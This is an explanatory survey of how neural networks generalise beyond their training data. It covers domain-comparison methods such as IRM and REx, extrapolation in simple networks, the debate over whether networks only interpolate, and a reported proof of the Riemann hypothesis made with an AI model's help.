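If the training data come from several known sources, or *domains*, a learning method can also use their variety by comparing them. For example, a cue that is more reliable in one hospital than in another may fail altogether in a third.

Coloured MNIST is a small test of this idea. The task is to classify handwritten digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Some labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and green matches the "5 to 9" label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape does in training, but a model that relies on it will misclassify most of the test images.

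Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced this test in 2019 together with *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM). IRM treats a network as a part that computes features followed by a final linear classifier, and looks for features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every domain. Shape meets this requirement because it is equally reliable in both domains, but colour does not, because the best classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in one domain and 90% confident in the other. Checking the requirement exactly would be too slow, so in practice training adds a penalty when a small change to the final classifier would improve the result in one of the domains.

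*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced a more direct method, REx, which compares the average losses, or risks, themselves. With m training domains, its simplest version minimises

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) + β × variance of (R₁, R₂, …, R_m)

where R₁ is the risk in the first domain and β sets the weight of the penalty. Dividing by m turns the sum into a mean without changing which solution is best, as long as β is divided by m too.

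In Coloured MNIST, with error rate as the risk, a classifier that uses colour has risks of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training domains, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. A classifier that uses shape has a risk of 0.25 in both, so the sum is 0.50 and the variance is zero. Ordinary training, where the variance weight β is zero, favours the colour classifier because its sum is lower. The shape classifier has the lower objective once β × 0.0025 exceeds 0.20, which requires a β above 80. In the test domain, the colour classifier is wrong 90% of the time and the shape classifier 25%.

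The method is named for extending the difference between the training domains beyond the range they cover. In any mixture of the two domains, the colour classifier's error rate is at most 0.20, so training for the worst mixture doesn't protect against a higher one. Weights of 8 and −7 also add up to 1, but they give a combined risk of 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90, which is the colour classifier's error rate in the test domain. A classifier with equal risks in both training domains has that same risk under any weights that add up to 1.

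In the experiments, the variance penalty gave 68.7% accuracy in the test domain and IRM gave 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training. A network trained on grey digits, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0%. REx also beat IRM when the training domains differed in how often particular digits or shades appeared. REx does badly when one domain is noisier than another. If one hospital mislabels 5% of its scans and another 20%, even the correct rule has a different risk at each, and the penalty pushes the network away from that rule.

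### Ordinary training under fair tuning

Every such method has settings, such as β, and the choice of settings can decide the result. The REx paper notes that some of its Coloured MNIST scores came from tuning on the test set, which would be impossible if the test domain were unknown. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of tests for comparing methods under the same rules. A common rule is to choose the settings using only held-out data from the training domains. They found that no method reliably beat ordinary training on pooled data from all the training domains. Taori and colleagues note that this resembles their own finding that special robustness methods rarely lift a model above the line.

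*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* then evaluated REx on four of the DomainBed tests. The figures are average accuracies in percent. DomainBed tests on each domain in turn, so its Coloured MNIST scores average over easy and hard cases.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | VLCS (four photo collections) | PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | OfficeHome (office and household objects in four styles) |
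|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

No method is consistently better than the others. The large advantage on Coloured MNIST disappeared, even though colour is as misleading there as before. This would be expected when settings are tuned on the training domains, because a classifier that uses colour scores higher there than one that ignores it. The result is therefore weaker evidence against comparing domains than against the hope of choosing the right settings without knowing what will change.

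Later work did improve results on DomainBed. In 2021, Junbum Cha and colleagues introduced a method that averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not compare the training domains. It beat the best earlier method by 1.6 percentage points on average across five datasets.

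## Fitting a function and testing it beyond the training range

Researchers disagree about what interpolation means for images, partly because the boundary of a large collection of web images is hard to define. For a function of a single number, the training range is easy to define. If every training example has an x between −3 and 3, then x = 2.5 is inside the range and x = 10 is outside.

### Straight lines and plateaus

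Most of these experiments use *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. With one input and one layer of ReLU units, an MLP computes

f(x) = c + a₁ × max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ × max(0, w₂x + b₂) + …

Each unit is zero on one side of its *breakpoint*, x = −b/w, and a straight line on the other. Their sum is made of straight segments and can change slope only at a breakpoint. Beyond the last breakpoint, it continues as a single straight line.

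Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the true curve has a height of 9 and a slope of 6. A network whose last segment matches both continues as

f(x) = 9 + 6 × (x − 3) = 6x − 9

At x = 4 this gives 15 instead of 16, which is still close. At x = 10 it gives 51 instead of 100. The error is (x − 3)², so it grows faster as x moves further from 3.

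More data from the same range does not help the network extrapolate. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 12 ReLU units on 5 to 150 evenly spaced points. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the breakpoints moved to better positions. Extra units or layers add breakpoints where there are data to fit, but the last segment is still straight.

A network of tanh units instead levels off, because tanh flattens towards −1 on one side and 1 on the other, and the sum of the units is constant once they have all flattened. Rocha and colleagues measured this with the sigmoid, a shifted and rescaled tanh. Their network levelled off near 20 at one end and 23 at the other, well above 9, because the units flattened one after another beyond the edge of the data. The prediction is bounded but x² is not, so the error grows without limit, although they call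 it bounded.

It is harder to predict how a network will extrapolate from the shape of GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in transformers. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but a GELU network fitted to x² generally slopes at both ends, because the fit takes units facing both ways and each group produces a sloping line at its own end. The network that Rocha and colleagues examined had slopes of 5.50 and −5.93 far from the data. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

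### When a straight line is enough

A ReLU network has a finite number of breakpoints, so its output along any straight line must eventually become straight, though possibly far from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the data end. They trained MLPs of various sizes on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin, and R² was always above 0.99. They also proved a version of this for idealised, infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, where the difference between the slope at a distance t from the origin and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

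ReLU networks should therefore extrapolate well only on functions that are nearly linear along every straight line out from the origin. In the experiments, they extrapolated well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on sums of absolute values such as |x₁| + |x₂|. They failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

A network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Suppose the true function is f(x) = x and every training example is positive. The function |x| fits these examples equally well, and a ReLU network can represent both. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when they held one input variable constant in training or gave it only negative values. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features never occur.

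This result helps to explain why some networks extrapolate on tasks that are far from linear. A *graph network* works on points joined by links, such as towns joined by roads. It applies the same small MLP to every link and combines the results at each town. One of its tasks is to find the shortest route from a starting town, which the Bellman-Ford algorithm does by repeating one step:

new distance to a town = minimum over its neighbours of (distance to the neighbour + length of the connecting road)

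If a town's two neighbours are 4 km and 2 km from the start, and the roads connecting them to the town are 3 km and 6 km long, the town's shortest distance from the start is the smaller of 7 and 8 km. The MLP in a network with a built-in minimum only needs to learn addition, which is linear and still works for roads ten times as long. Many graph networks add up the results from the neighbours instead, so their MLP would have to learn the minimum, which is not linear. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with unfamiliar sizes, structures and road lengths, and the built-in minimum did clearly better. The choice mattered much less on familiar kinds of graph.

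They got a similar improvement by changing the inputs of a network that predicts how bodies move under gravity. For each pair of bodies, they supplied the mass of one multiplied by the displacement between them and divided by the cube of their distance. The network could have computed this quantity from the original inputs, so it added no information, but supplying it left the network only linear steps to learn.

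Both improvements required someone who already knew the algorithm or the law of gravity. The choice of training examples also matters. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proves that graph networks can extrapolate some algorithms to arbitrarily large graphs if training uses suitable penalties and a carefully chosen training set, and the input features stay within a limited range.

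### Copying even and odd numbers

Whether an input is outside the training range can depend on how it is written. If a network is trained only on even numbers, 7 is within the range as a quantity, because it lies between 6 and 8. In binary, 7 is 0111, which is outside the range because every even number ends in 0.

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained a network with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network learned the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers, but when trained only on even numbers it failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, for example, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference. When Marcus informally asked people about a shorter version of the puzzle, they consistently copied the last digit correctly.

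The cause lies in how training adjusts the weights. After each example, the weight from a hidden unit h to an output unit j changes by

learning rate × (target for j − output of j) × output of j × (1 − output of j) × activation of h

The formula contains the target and output of unit j but not those of any other output unit. The last output unit had a target of 0 in every example, so training pushed its output towards 0 whatever the input was. The other nine units learned to copy, but under this formula their learning had no effect on the tenth. The weights leading from the last input unit did not change, because the formula multiplies each change by that unit's activation, which was always 0.

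The output units share a hidden layer, but each one still has to learn separately how to use it. More experience with the last digit does not solve the problem either. In a later chapter, *Relations between Variables* (2003), Marcus describes a four-digit network with an extra input indicating whether to copy a number or swap its 0s and 1s. The network trained on swapping with all 16 numbers, then on copying with even numbers only. It still could not copy 1111, although the last input had often been 1 during the swapping task.

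Marcus accepts that the network's answer is reasonable, since a final 0 had been right every time, but objects that people generalise differently. His argument applies only to networks that learn each weight independently. A single linear unit that receives the whole number as one quantity can learn to multiply by 1 from a few examples, and will then copy any number. A convolutional filter that had learned to copy nine digits would also copy the tenth.

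### Drifting towards a constant

Networks with thousands of inputs, such as image classifiers, often neither follow a straight line nor repeat a habit from one input unit. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that their predictions tend to drift towards one particular constant as the inputs become less familiar. This is the best answer a model could give without looking at the input:

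best constant = the value c that minimises the average of L(c, y) over the training labels y

The best constant prediction is the one that minimises training loss when the network ignores its input. It is the average label for a network trained to minimise squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for an ordinary classifier. Kang and colleagues measured how easily a small separate model could tell each test set from the training data. Across eight datasets of images and text, the main network's predictions were closer to the best constant when the test set was easier to tell apart. Schott and colleagues' results on robot photographs fit this pattern, since estimates of positions outside the training range drifted back towards the average.

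Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. For familiar images, the signals in a network lie mostly along a few directions that the next layer's weights respond to strongly. Signals from unfamiliar images fit those directions less well, so they shrink from layer to layer, leaving the effect of the biases, the fixed values that each layer adds. When the researchers set the signal near the end of a network to zero, the output was close to the best constant prediction.

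This does not contradict the results from the x² networks, whose outputs follow lines that grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities cannot exceed 1, and that many large networks contain layers that keep their signals within bounds. The small x² networks have neither restriction.

The drift is useful when the constant happens to be a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for naming an image's class correctly, −4 for naming the wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. One model predicted the points for each option and chose the highest. With ten equally common classes, the average score for naming any particular class is

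0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

so a model that drifts to the averages will decline. On four datasets, this model declined more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier almost never did, because declining is never the correct class in its training data. The two scored about the same on familiar images, and the gap in favour of the cautious model widened as the shift grew.

The drift towards an average prediction is not yet a reliable safeguard. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images, and cannot say in advance which shifts will cause the drift. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible average can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong number, because people are less likely to notice that it is wrong.

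### One interval, many continuations

A better training method cannot remove the underlying problem, because the data do not determine what comes next. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate this with sin x between −π and π and a polynomial that closely follows it there:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

At x = π the two differ by only 0.007. At x = 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

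With noisy data, it can be practically impossible to tell two such functions apart. Aguilar and colleagues prove that if they typically differ by ε inside the training range, and there are n examples with random noise of size σ, then no test on those examples can guarantee a chance of picking the right one above

Φ(√n × ε / (2σ))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. With 100 examples, a difference of 0.01 and noise of 0.5, this is 54%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

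Perfect data would rule out this polynomial but not every alternative. A function could equal sin x up to π and stay at zero afterwards. *BEACONS* (2026) notes that infinitely many functions agree on any given region and differ outside it. The same difficulty arises in Zhao's two worlds, where the labels differ only for chairs photographed from below.

Aguilar and colleagues trained several models on sin x between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. Some received x as input, and others received sin x and cos x. The models included a network with five layers of tanh units, TabPFN, which is a large pretrained model for tables of data, and SINDy, which searches for a short equation. The errors are percentages of the sine's average size, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

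| Model | Inputs | Error inside the range | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3 | 155.9 |
| Network | sin x, cos x | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2 | 226.2 |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| SINDy | x | 0.0 | over 9,999 |
| SINDy | sin x, cos x | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The new inputs, sin x and cos x, turn extrapolation into interpolation. Both repeat every 2π, so x = 1 and x = 1 + 2π produce identical inputs. Every test input therefore matches one from the training range. The example is also very easy, because one of the two inputs is the answer.

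The inputs sin x and cos x help only if the function is periodic. The network with these inputs has an error of 99.8% when measured against the polynomial instead of the sine. A pretrained model can contain a similar assumption even if no one supplied it for the task. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the sine from its past values with an error of 8.9%, but it also continued values of the polynomial as a sine wave.

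Astronomical data provide a harder test. By Kepler's third law, the time a planet takes to go round its star depends on its distance a and the star's mass M:

log(time) = 1.5 × log a − 0.5 × log M + constant

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets close to their stars and tested them on 481 planets further out. A network that received a and M had an error of 6.9% on nearby planets and 79.0% on distant ones. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8% on the distant planets, and its estimates of the two multipliers were 1.493 and −0.493. A network that received the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9% on the distant planets. Taking logarithms makes the relationship linear, but the distant planets remain outside the training range, so the model also has to continue in a straight line.

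### Remedies as added assumptions

Other remedies build an assumption into the model instead of into its inputs. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) introduced Snake, an activation function that adds a squared sine wave to a straight line. A network of Snake units continued sin x at the right frequency, but the waves' height was slightly wrong. ReLU and tanh networks fitted the same training points but did not continue the wave.

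The paper also proves that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function, but training may not find the right weights. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that Snake networks often raised their frequency as far as possible instead of finding the correct one. When the frequency was adjustable, they could not learn even the Snake function.

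Arithmetic units assume that the answer involves operations such as multiplication. Xu and colleagues describe designs that take logarithms, add them and reverse the logarithm:

a × b = exp(log a + log b)

For positive numbers, this reduces multiplication to addition, which a network can extrapolate.

Equation learners such as SINDy assume that a few terms from a chosen list are enough to describe the function. When the list held only powers of x, SINDy fitted the sine almost perfectly inside the training range but was very inaccurate outside it. It was right everywhere when the list included sine and cosine. Powers of x were the right choice when the data came from the polynomial.

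Training results may not reveal a wrong assumption. In another periodic task, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Its typical error outside the training range was 0.258, compared with 0.008 at the correct frequency and 0.554 with the raw inputs. Inside the range, the error was smaller at the wrong frequency (0.004) than at the correct one (0.008).

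One partial check is to hold back the examples nearest the edge of the training range, where rival functions begin to differ. It can only compare candidates that someone has thought of. In 300 trials with the sine, Aguilar and colleagues used this check to choose among four kinds of input and picked sine and cosine every time. When they held back examples from throughout the range, as is usual, they picked sine and cosine 81% of the time and polynomials otherwise.

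### Guarantees

If reliable limits on the true function are known, a simple correction is guaranteed not to make predictions worse overall. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) defines a set of functions that must include the true one, then replaces the model's prediction with the nearest function in the set. As a simplified example, suppose the value at x = 10 is known to lie between 80 and 120. Replacing the ReLU network's 51 with 80, the nearest allowed value, reduces its error from 49 to 20. The guarantee fails if the limits are wrong.

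*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) relies on smoothness instead. It studies *holomorphic* functions, which can be written near any point as a sum of powers, each multiplied by a constant. Two such functions that agree exactly on an interval also agree beyond it, which rules out a function that matches a sine on the interval and then stays at zero. But real data can't show exact agreement, and tiny differences can grow quickly. A polynomial of degree 10 that stays within 0.001 of zero for x between −1 and 1 can reach 7.6 at x = 1.5.

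For functions of few variables, this forces a choice between fast learning that is extremely sensitive to errors and stable learning that is much slower. Adcock and colleagues show that the stable option can cost much less when there are very many variables and the function depends more and more smoothly on the later ones. Suppose every variable lies between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω afterwards. With m noise-free examples, the largest error outside the training range shrinks roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), for some p between 0 and 1, if

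[(ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1] × (b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε

Each variable has its own b, which is smaller when the function depends more smoothly on that variable, and ε is a fixed allowance. The values of b must also shrink quickly enough from one variable to the next.

With p = ½, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m. The expression in square brackets equals 2.8 for ω = 1.1 and 16.9 for ω = 1.5, so the values of b must add up to about a sixth as much to extend the range by 50% instead of 10%. Within the permitted range, the error shrinks at about the same rate as inside the training range. Older guarantees add a penalty for the distance between training and test data, and more examples do not reduce this penalty.

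The theorem for networks assumes the best possible fit from a specially constructed family of tanh networks, and ordinary training may not find that fit. In one experiment, Adcock and colleagues trained an ordinary network to estimate the weight of an aircraft wing. Its error outside the training range fell steadily as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than its error inside the range.

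These results count against the strongest claim of Rocha and colleagues, that a model generalises beyond its data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. The networks in the theorem approximate the function, but they become more accurate outside the training range with more data, up to a distance set by the function's smoothness.

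## The dispute over whether networks only interpolate

A ReLU network fitted to a curve between −3 and 3 leaves that range in a straight line, whatever the curve does next. Critics of deep learning argue that image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models fail for the same underlying reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A network predicts well only within the region its training data cover.
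2. New situations lie outside that region.
3. Networks therefore fail in new situations.

The conclusion follows only if "region" has the same meaning in both premises. The meaning is obvious for a function of one number, but researchers have proposed several definitions for photographs and disagree about whether any of them makes both premises true.

### Marcus and Chollet

*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) calls the covered region the *training space* and describes it as a cloud of points around the training examples. Marcus argues that networks can interpolate inside this space but cannot extrapolate beyond it. The main evidence is the number-copying experiment, in which the network correctly copied some even numbers it had not trained on, but no odd ones.

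Marcus treats many other weaknesses as extensions of this problem, including networks' need for huge amounts of data, their vulnerability to adversarial images and A3C's failures in altered versions of Breakout. The standard remedies are consistent with this view, since convolution lets a network apply what it has learned to new positions but not to other kinds of change, and data augmentation enlarges the training space without teaching the network to generalise beyond it.

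When the inputs are ten binary digits, it is easy to see that odd numbers are outside the training space, but Marcus gives no rule for deciding whether a particular photograph or sentence is outside the training space of a large network.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, made a similar argument in a 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. He called what networks do *local generalisation*, and wrote that their outputs quickly stop making sense if new inputs differ even slightly from the training data. He argued that people are capable of *extreme generalisation*, adapting to new situations with little or no new data. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn how to land a rocket on the moon, while engineers can work out the solution from physics and succeed within a few attempts.

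The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* puts the claim more precisely, saying that networks can cope with "known unknowns". These are kinds of variation that developers anticipated and that the training data cover extensively, such as different camera angles in photographs of pets. This version is easier to defend than the 2017 wording. Cooper and colleagues' networks recognised aeroplanes in flat rotations they had seen only on other aeroplanes, which is more than a slight difference but still a familiar kind of variation.

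Chollet also explains interpolation between images using the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a tiny, smoothly connected part of the space of all possible images. Moving along the manifold can gradually change one handwritten digit into another through a series of pictures that all look like digits, while averaging the two pictures pixel by pixel usually produces something that isn't a digit. In Chollet's account, a network interpolates by moving along the manifold, and this works only where the training examples are dense.

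### The convex hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, replied with an exact definition of the covered region. They use the *convex hull*, which contains every weighted average of the training examples:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

A network interpolates if the new input is in the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates otherwise. If each input is a single number, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest.

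The more dimensions the data has, the more ways a new point can fall outside the hull. Suppose a new photograph has a 99% chance of being within the training range on any one measurement, independently of the others. The chance that it is within range on every measurement is 90% for 10 measurements, but only 0.004% for 1,000. It is even less likely to be inside the hull, because an unfamiliar combination of familiar values can also fall outside it.

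Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point is inside the hull of N earlier ones falls to zero if

N < 2^(d/2) / d

The right-hand side is 1,024/20, or about 51, for d = 20 and about 11 trillion for d = 100. A typical input image for a classifier has 150,528 dimensions.

They also state that the chance rises to 1 if N is larger than this, but it is safer to treat the formula as a minimum for N. In 20 dimensions, half of a ball's volume is in the outermost 3.4% of its radius. A new point that far out can be inside the hull only if some training point is further out in the same direction, and less than a ten-trillionth of the ball's volume is in that region. Enclosing a typical new point would therefore take trillions of examples, not the 51 given by the formula. This correction strengthens their case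 that interpolation is rare.

Real images do not fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured how many test images were inside the hull of the training images. For small patches from the middle of each image, the share fell towards zero as the patches grew, even though the largest contained just 147 colour values. They then repeated the measurement with features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The network describes each image with 512 numbers, and they picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull.

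| Dataset | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90 | 26 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95 | 52 | 14 |

They conclude that networks in use are almost always extrapolating, and that this is not a sign of failure, since many of these networks work extremely well. If the covered region is defined as the hull, the claim that networks predict well only inside it is false.

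But the figures in the table reflect the geometry of hulls more than the behaviour of networks. The ResNet-18's output for a photograph is the same whether researchers look at 10 of the network's features or 30, yet the photograph can count as interpolation in one case and extrapolation in the other. An untrained ResNet-18, which cannot recognise anything, gave almost the same figures for ImageNet (91%, 30% and 3%). All the images also came from ordinary test sets, so the result is not evidence that networks can handle unusual poses or new camera positions.

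### Points on a curve

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts these measurements but argues that they were made in the wrong space. He illustrates this with two neurons that respond to a single quantity, each most strongly to a different value.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the quantity is the tilt of a line. One neuron responds most to 0° and the other to 60°. Each neuron's response is 1 at its preferred tilt, 0.7 at 30° away and 0.24 at 60° away.

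| Tilt | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.24 |
| 30° (test) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 60° (training) | 0.24 | 1 |

The test tilt is halfway between the training tilts. On a graph of the two responses, the hull of the training points is the straight line between them, whose midpoint is (0.62, 0.62). The test point, (0.7, 0.7), is not on that line, because the responses follow a curve as the tilt changes, and every tilt between 0° and 60° gives a point off the line. A test point can therefore be between the training points along the curve and still be outside their hull.

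Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They built artificial data that followed a one-dimensional path winding through a space of many dimensions. The number of examples needed to enclose a new point still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the whole path. Both sides therefore agree about the geometry but disagree about whether to measure the hull in the surrounding space or along the path.

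To find the path in real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 values in the last layer before the output. A second network then compressed these values into a bottleneck of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructed all 128 from them. If the classifier was as accurate with the reconstructed values as with the originals, the bottleneck had kept all the information needed for classification.

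Four to eight dimensions were enough, and in that space almost all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. More accurate networks needed fewer dimensions. These networks were therefore interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Balestriero and colleagues also found 90% or more of test images inside the hull when they used only ten features. With so few dimensions, tens of thousands of training images enclose nearly all the test images. Bonnasse-Gahot has a better reason for using a small space, however, because his few dimensions preserve the classifier's accuracy, whereas Balestriero and colleagues picked their features at random.

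His other finding is more useful for predicting errors. With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare them with the images outside. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether the network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor. Networks tended to be right about images just outside the hull but close to a training image, and were more often wrong about images inside the hull but far from any training image.

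Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as support for Chollet's local generalisation. The support is fairly weak, because an oddly written digit is both far from the training examples and hard to read, so distance may not be what causes the errors. He also used only ordinary test images from two small datasets, so the experiments do not show where a tipped-over bus would end up in a network's feature space.

### Five definitions and three inputs

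Besides the hull and the distance to training data, researchers use two other definitions of interpolation. Under the first, a network interpolates when the factors that produced the image, such as position and angle, are within their training range. Under the second, it interpolates when the image is in the *support* of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that the training source could have produced. The table applies all four definitions to an ordinary test photograph, the same photograph moved by one pixel, and an object turned about an axis that never varied in training. Where no one has measured the answer, the entry follows from the definition.

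| Covered region | Ordinary test photo | Moved by one pixel | Unseen rotation axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull in pixels | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Hull in learned features | Inside with few dimensions, outside with many | Usually the same as before the move | Depends on the network |
| Close to training data | Usually inside | Depends on how distance is measured | Usually outside |
| Range of underlying factors | Inside | Inside | Outside |
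| Support of the distribution | Inside | Inside | Outside, if the source never turns objects that way |
| *What networks do* | *Usually right* | *Usually the same answer, but up to about 30% change in the worst tests* | *Often wrong, though some views work* |

The hull in pixels can't predict failure, because all three inputs are outside it.

The range of underlying factors does predict the trouble with new rotation axes, and experimenters can specify it before training. It doesn't predict the failures under one-pixel shifts, which fall within that range because networks train on random crops. Someone also has to decide which factors count. In Madan and colleagues' tests, each factor was within its range, but the combinations of car and angle were new.

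Support gives the same answers as the range of factors in these cases, but it is nearly useless for models trained on web images. Almost any photograph has a tiny chance of appearing on the web, so almost nothing is outside the support. Support also doesn't distinguish a view that appears a million times in the training data from one that might have appeared once.

Distance allows for degrees, which fits the evidence better. For example, Azulay and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts change a network's answer more often for untypical photographs. But distance leaves out the direction of a change, which also matters, since Siddiqui and colleagues' networks did better between two training views than equally far beyond them. It also matters how distance is measured. If a shirt has black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the photograph sideways by one pixel swaps the two colours. The two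 pictures are very far apart in pixel values but look the same to a person.

Using learned features avoids the problem with the shirt, but it can make the argument circular. Suppose a network misclassifies a tipped-over bus, and a defender of the argument says the bus must have been off the manifold the network had learned. If the only evidence for this is the wrong answer, then the claim that networks fail outside the region they have learned is true by definition and can't be used to predict when they will fail.

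One of Bonnasse-Gahot's additional measures, the distance to the nearest training image of the *correct* class, comes close to this. Calculating it requires already knowing the right answer, and in a space that training has arranged by class, being far from the correct class is almost the same as being misclassified. His main measure uses the nearest training image of any class, so it does not have this problem.

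Even a distance from the training data that researchers calculate in advance can be misleading if it uses the network's own features. An adversarial photograph of a dog can have features like those of ordinary cat photographs, so it counts as close to the training data even though the network misclassifies it.

To avoid circularity, researchers have to define the region before they see the network's outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues did this by choosing the training angles themselves, and Kang and colleagues did it by training a separate model to tell test images from training images.

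In the philosophical paper *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are outside the hull of the training data but close to interpolation on the manifold. This settles the dispute over what counts as interpolation. Freeborn also expects networks to do badly beyond the manifold, but this can't be tested until someone says how to find the manifold's edge without using the network's errors.

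Freeborn also argues that the dispute is a proxy for a harder one about whether networks understand anything. In Freeborn's view, understanding comes in degrees and requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and networks often have such understanding in disconnected fragments. This account fits uneven results, such as a network recognising an aeroplane in one unfamiliar orientation but not another, better than a single boundary between interpolation and extrapolation does.

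### Interpolation as zero training error

Statisticians also use "interpolation" to mean that a model fits every training example exactly, regardless of where new inputs lie. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this sense with their own definition.

A model can interpolate in this sense without generalising. *Deep Learning with Python* includes an experiment that randomly shuffles the labels of the MNIST digits. A small network can still lower its training loss by memorising which label goes with which picture, but its performance on held-out digits doesn't improve, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures.

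A model with zero training error can also generalise well. As networks get larger, their test error often falls at first, rises around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*, and Freeborn describes it as evidence that a network able to memorise can still learn general patterns. Saying that large networks "operate in the interpolation regime" usually means that they fit all their training data, which does not support Marcus or Chollet.

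### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus and Chollet made their claims about deep learning in general, so evidence from outside image recognition is relevant too. In 2017, Chollet wrote that deep learning models could not program, plan long-term or do anything else that requires reasoning, however much data they had. Even the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* describes a language model as "helpless" when a problem has no direct equivalent in its training data.

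In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certify that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

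Claude could not have retrieved this proof from its training data, because no proof existed. It worked with Levent Alpöge, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of how they divided the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas, which already worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right way to carry them over to the full problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. Among other things, it suggested how long a crucial chain of mathematical transformations should be. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

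Anyone who still holds that networks only interpolate has to explain what "interpolate" means in this case. It could mean that Claude only combined familiar ideas, and its argument does descend from an older method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If interpolation includes finding such a connection, a network that only interpolates can solve problems that nobody has solved before, so it doesn't follow that networks fail in new situations.

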